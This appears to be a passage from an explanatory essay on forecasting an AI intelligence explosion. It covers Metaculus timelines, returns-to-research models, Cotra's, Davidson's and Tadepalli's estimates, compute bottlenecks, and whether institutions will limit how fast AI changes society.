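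Adding the medians of two waits doesn't generally give the median of the total. Suppose two independent waits each have a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting ten. Each has a median of one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both are short, so the median total is 11 years. A rough calculation like this from the Metaculus ranges puts the median date for superintelligence at around 2032. If the two waits tend to be short together, the date moves earlier, toward January 2030. The crowd therefore seems to expect general AI and superintelligence at about the same time. This is odd but not contradictory, because the general AI question includes a robotics test that could delay its resolution.

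The growth forecast is harder to reconcile with superintelligence. The world economy has been growing at about 3% a year, which makes it 16% larger after five years. At the forecast rate of 7.4%, it would be 43% larger. That would be remarkable for the whole world, but China grew faster for three decades without AI. Yet the crowd's range implies roughly a 60% chance that superintelligence will exist within five years of weakly general AI. Either forecasters think superintelligence would take years to have much effect on the economy, or the 35 people who answered the growth question disagree with the 357 who answered the superintelligence question.

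The employment forecast is more drastic. About 60% of American adults have a job now, so a fall to 39.7% would mean that one job in three disappears. But under the site's usual weighting, the newest six of those 28 forecasts carry half the weight. Some of the other answers look like noise. The median for average world income is about 8% higher when forecasters count only biological humans than when they include digital ones. Yet forecasters on the site give only a 4.5% chance that human minds will be uploaded by then, and if digital people are that unlikely, the two medians should be almost identical.

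The 1% forecast for extinction deserves the least trust, even though more people answered that question than any other about life after AGI. If extinction happened, nobody would be around to reward forecasters who had given it a high probability, so anyone who cares about their score should answer close to zero, whatever they believe.

### How fast could a takeoff go?

A takeoff model describes what happens during the waiting time instead of guessing its length. AI does research that improves software, and better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which then do more research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level, a single leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. This assumes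 that such AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas go first. Modelers summarize the balance in a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the workforce, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. It therefore takes

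2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. Progress fades if r is below 1, stays at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1, for as long as it stays there:

| r | Each doubling takes | Efficiency gain before the pace is tenfold | Time this takes, if the first doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the one before | Never tenfold | – |
| 1 | The same time | Never tenfold | – |
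| 1.07 | 0.96 of the one before | 2 quadrillion-fold | Nearly 7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 of the one before | 1 million-fold | Nearly 3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 of the one before | 130-fold | 13 months |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

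An r slightly above 1 technically means runaway growth, but software might reach its limits long before anyone noticed much acceleration. In the table, software at r = 1.9 has to become 130 times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast, which seems possible given how much it has improved already. At r = 1.2 it has to become a million times as efficient, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

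### Ten times the labor for twice the progress

Those calculations begin when AI does all the research, which hasn't happened yet. Cotra estimated in November that AI must speed up research work about tenfold to double Anthropic's overall progress. That estimate applies to the earlier stage, when AI does only part of the research.

Her figure depends on how much of AI progress normally comes from algorithms. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of 3.2, then twice the pace means growing a hundredfold a year. Hardware still contributes only 3.2, so algorithms have to contribute about 32, or 3.2 × 3.2 × 3.2, which means improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms normally account for two-thirds of progress instead of half, they have to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

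It also depends on how much labor matters compared with experiments. Cotra weights them equally, but the answer changes a lot if labor matters less:

| Overall progress | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labor, if it matters as much as experiments | Labor, if it matters half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 5.8x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x | 14x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x | 27x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x | 125x |

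These figures are based on the assumption that algorithms normally account for half of progress. The 1.4x row matches the estimate METR got when it included other companies' models, and the 1.7x row matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of AI's own contribution.

The table leaves out Cotra's final adjustment, for ideas getting harder to find. When progress ran at the old pace, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more hardware each year. The human staff is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress from slowing down again.

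She imagines everyone at Anthropic getting ten days for each day that passes outside. She warns against picturing this as each researcher gaining nine new colleagues, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much useful work in an hour as one person. She doubts that the company could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

Cotra infers from this calculation that AI is already doing a great deal of the work, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A skeptic could answer that ten times the labor has only doubled the pace. On the same assumptions, quadrupling the original pace would take 49 times the original labor, more than five times what the first doubling took, even if ideas did not get harder to find. But Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x in April and about 12x by the fall. If those reports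 are accurate and comparable, another fivefold increase at that rate would take less than a year.

### Davidson's one-year takeoff

Tom Davidson's toy model gives one of the fastest paths to superintelligence. According to Lifland and colleagues, it takes about a year if there is a "software-only singularity," in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software without extra hardware. The model assumes this acceleration and estimates how long it would take to produce superintelligence, so the result is little evidence about whether the acceleration will happen.

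In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop between AI and AI research into steps and asks what METR's assessment implies for each. Better AI has supplied much more research labor than he expected. He is less sure that more labor will keep producing more research, since the hardware for experiments could become a bottleneck later. Some recent progress also seems to have come from AI being easier to improve than he had thought, which slightly strengthens the last step, from research to better AI.

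He concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he used to think but "far from inevitable." He is less confident than Lifland and colleagues, who cite his model in support of their 2027 dates. He also expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the acceleration doesn't compound, so a forecaster who doesn't expect an intelligence explosion should still expect AI to improve much faster than it did in the early 2020s.

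### The slowest step

Economists have a general reason to doubt runaway growth. When a process has steps that can't replace one another, its speed comes to depend on whichever step nobody can improve. Suppose a trip takes six hours in the air and four hours getting to and from the airports. A plane ten times as fast would cut the trip from ten hours to 4.6, but no plane could cut it below four.

William Nordhaus looked for signs in economic data that computers and other capital were replacing scarcer inputs fast enough for growth to take off. Most of his tests suggested that no takeoff was near. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which machines take over tasks one after another, and essential tasks that are hard to automate hold back the whole economy.

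Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies that model to AI research. If AI can do a share α of the research tasks and people do the rest, then unlimited AI labor can multiply research output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With Tadepalli's value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. Sustained acceleration therefore requires AI to take on a growing share of the tasks. It also requires each chip to do more work, because otherwise automating more tasks just spreads the same chips more thinly.

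Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns to research, like r, and both have to stay above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the growing share of tasks (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Runaway progress occurred in 49% of simulations.

That 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency growth, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Progress never ran away in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. In the earlier table, even at a central value of 1.07, efficiency has to improve two quadrillion-fold before the pace of progress is tenfold.

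Tadepalli's result also shows how far a conditional forecast can exceed the overall probability. If Davidson's condition has a 49% chance of holding, and his takeoff then has an even chance of finishing within a year, the overall chance of superintelligence within a year by this route is about a quarter. This estimate combines two different models very loosely, and Tadepalli's leaves out the hardware that companies need for experiments and training. Including it would lower the 49% unless experiments don't matter.

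#### Experiments, chips and training runs

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether labor can replace experiments. They examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between researchers and computing power as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond by buying much more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

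The same data gave opposite answers under two measures of computing power. With the ordinary measure, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power was 2.58, so each can easily replace the other. When computing power was measured by how many experiments near the size of a leading model the companies could run, the elasticity was about zero. At zero, extra researchers, however brilliant, achieve nothing without extra experiments. The number of these experiments that companies can run may fall even as computing gets cheaper, because the leading models keep getting bigger.

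Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. They don't claim to know which answer is right.

Davidson argues that the strictest version of this bottleneck can no longer be true, because AI has increased the labor available for research and the pace of progress has roughly doubled even though hardware growth hasn't sped up. His argument depends on METR being right that AI is the main cause of the speedup. It also doesn't exclude a bottleneck at four or ten times the old pace, which he thinks was always more plausible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

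AI researchers might also learn more from smaller experiments. Companies already extrapolate from models far smaller than their best ones, and cleverer researchers could presumably do it better. But some methods may work only at large scale, and even a very clever researcher couldn't discover that by testing them on a small model.

Chips and electricity are less flexible than software. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, so it can't feed back into research as quickly. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and an AI that designed its successor in an afternoon would still have to wait for the training to finish. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main training run, or by making training more efficient, but nobody has shown how much either can help.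 When the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues more strongly against a runaway. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but he published in September, six weeks before METR's assessment, and that claim now looks wrong. His argument that each further gain is harder to achieve than the last still holds, and Chan and colleagues agree that automation was not yet enough to set off an intelligence explosion. They expect newer systems to get close to that point soon, so much of the disagreement is about how quickly the loop is strengthening.

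### Will institutions set the pace?

Even if AI research does accelerate out of control, its effects might spread slowly through the rest of society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will limit how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

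Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but the trials that test whether a drug is safe and effective take years. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently. The date of a cure therefore depends partly on decisions that people haven't made yet.

The usual reply is that AI companies don't need a hospital's or a school's cooperation to automate their own research. They can use a better model to help build the next one almost immediately, and outsiders might not know. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Slow institutions would then delay only the effects of a takeoff, and those effects would eventually come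 from AI far more capable than the institutions had prepared for.

Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt that AI research will accelerate out of control on its own. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended tasks, which are common in real research. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. An automated system described by Chan and colleagues did get a paper through peer review, but at a workshop, where the bar is usually lower than at the main conference.

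In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thinks that AI research falls on the easy side of that chasm. Patel, a podcaster, now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he had put it most of a decade away. He argues that in mathematics, new concepts matter more than settling conjectures. AI companies instead care mainly about whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and they can test that. Persistent trial and error, combined with ideas from neighboring fields, could therefore advance AI research considerably.

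This argument is good for the many small improvements that make up most AI progress. It is weaker when each test requires an enormous training run, or when the hard part is deciding what "better" means. METR's staff found AI-designed evaluations only just good enough in November, which suggests that judgment is still a problem, but a shrinking one. Even if Patel is right about most of the research, the remaining tasks could still determine how fast research goes, as in Tadepalli's model.

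The institutional argument also works better for benefits than for dangers. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Waiting for institutions to adapt would therefore delay the vaccine but not the virus. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this, and call society's resilience to such shocks the most neglected defense against AI risks.

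Chan and colleagues concede that even AI that surpasses people at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress, because it would still have to run physical experiments, find suppliers for specialized materials and comply with regulations. The Metaculus forecast of 7.4% growth fits that possibility better than one in which superintelligence removes every obstacle.

### Which forecasts hold up best?

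In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* that full automation of AI research would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future." Four months later he co-authored Chan and colleagues' paper, which makes many forecasts about that future. The two positions are compatible because most of the paper's forecasts depend on explicit conditions and few have dates.

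The safest prediction is that AI will stay within physical limits. No AI will send a signal faster than light or run a computer without energy. But today's technology is so far from most such limits that they rule out very little. As with the population formula, something else will probably stop the growth first.

Construction times are more useful, at least at first. For the first year or two after the threshold, AI companies will mostly have to use chips from factories that already exist or are nearly finished. A forecaster can estimate that supply quite well without knowing anything about the AI that will use it. The estimate gets worse with time, since AI might design factories that are quicker to build, or robots that build them, though those robots would also have to be made in factories.

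The ranges in the Metaculus answers follow a similar pattern. For the population five years after AGI, the upper end is only about 10% above the lower end, while for the wait until superintelligence it is 14 times the lower end. Forecasters can be confident and wrong, but they have good reason to be more confident about population, since most of the people being counted have already been born.

Conditional statements can still hold beyond the threshold, even when nobody knows whether the condition will be met. If r stays above 1 and hardware doesn't limit it, AI progress will accelerate. If AI speeds up drug discovery and regulators change nothing, trials will become a larger share of the wait for a new medicine. Sarma and colleagues compare this with military planning, in which planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Such statements are useful only if they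 could turn out false, unlike "AI will change everything unless something stops it."

Forecasts of specific dates are unreliable beyond the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast AI accelerates can make a dramatic difference to when things happen. Changing r has this effect. Lowering it from 1.9 to 1.2 delays the tenfold pace from 13 months to nearly three years, and at 0.95 there is no such date. All three values are within Tadepalli's range for efficiency, so a forecaster who names a month for superintelligence is claiming to know r far more precisely than anyone has measured it.

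Particular inventions are even harder to forecast, because describing one in enough detail to predict it is much of the work of inventing it. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and building objects atom by atom among the things an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades. AI better than every human researcher would probably find some cures sooner than people would. Nobody can say which diseases it would cure first, or whether building things atom by atom will ever be practical.
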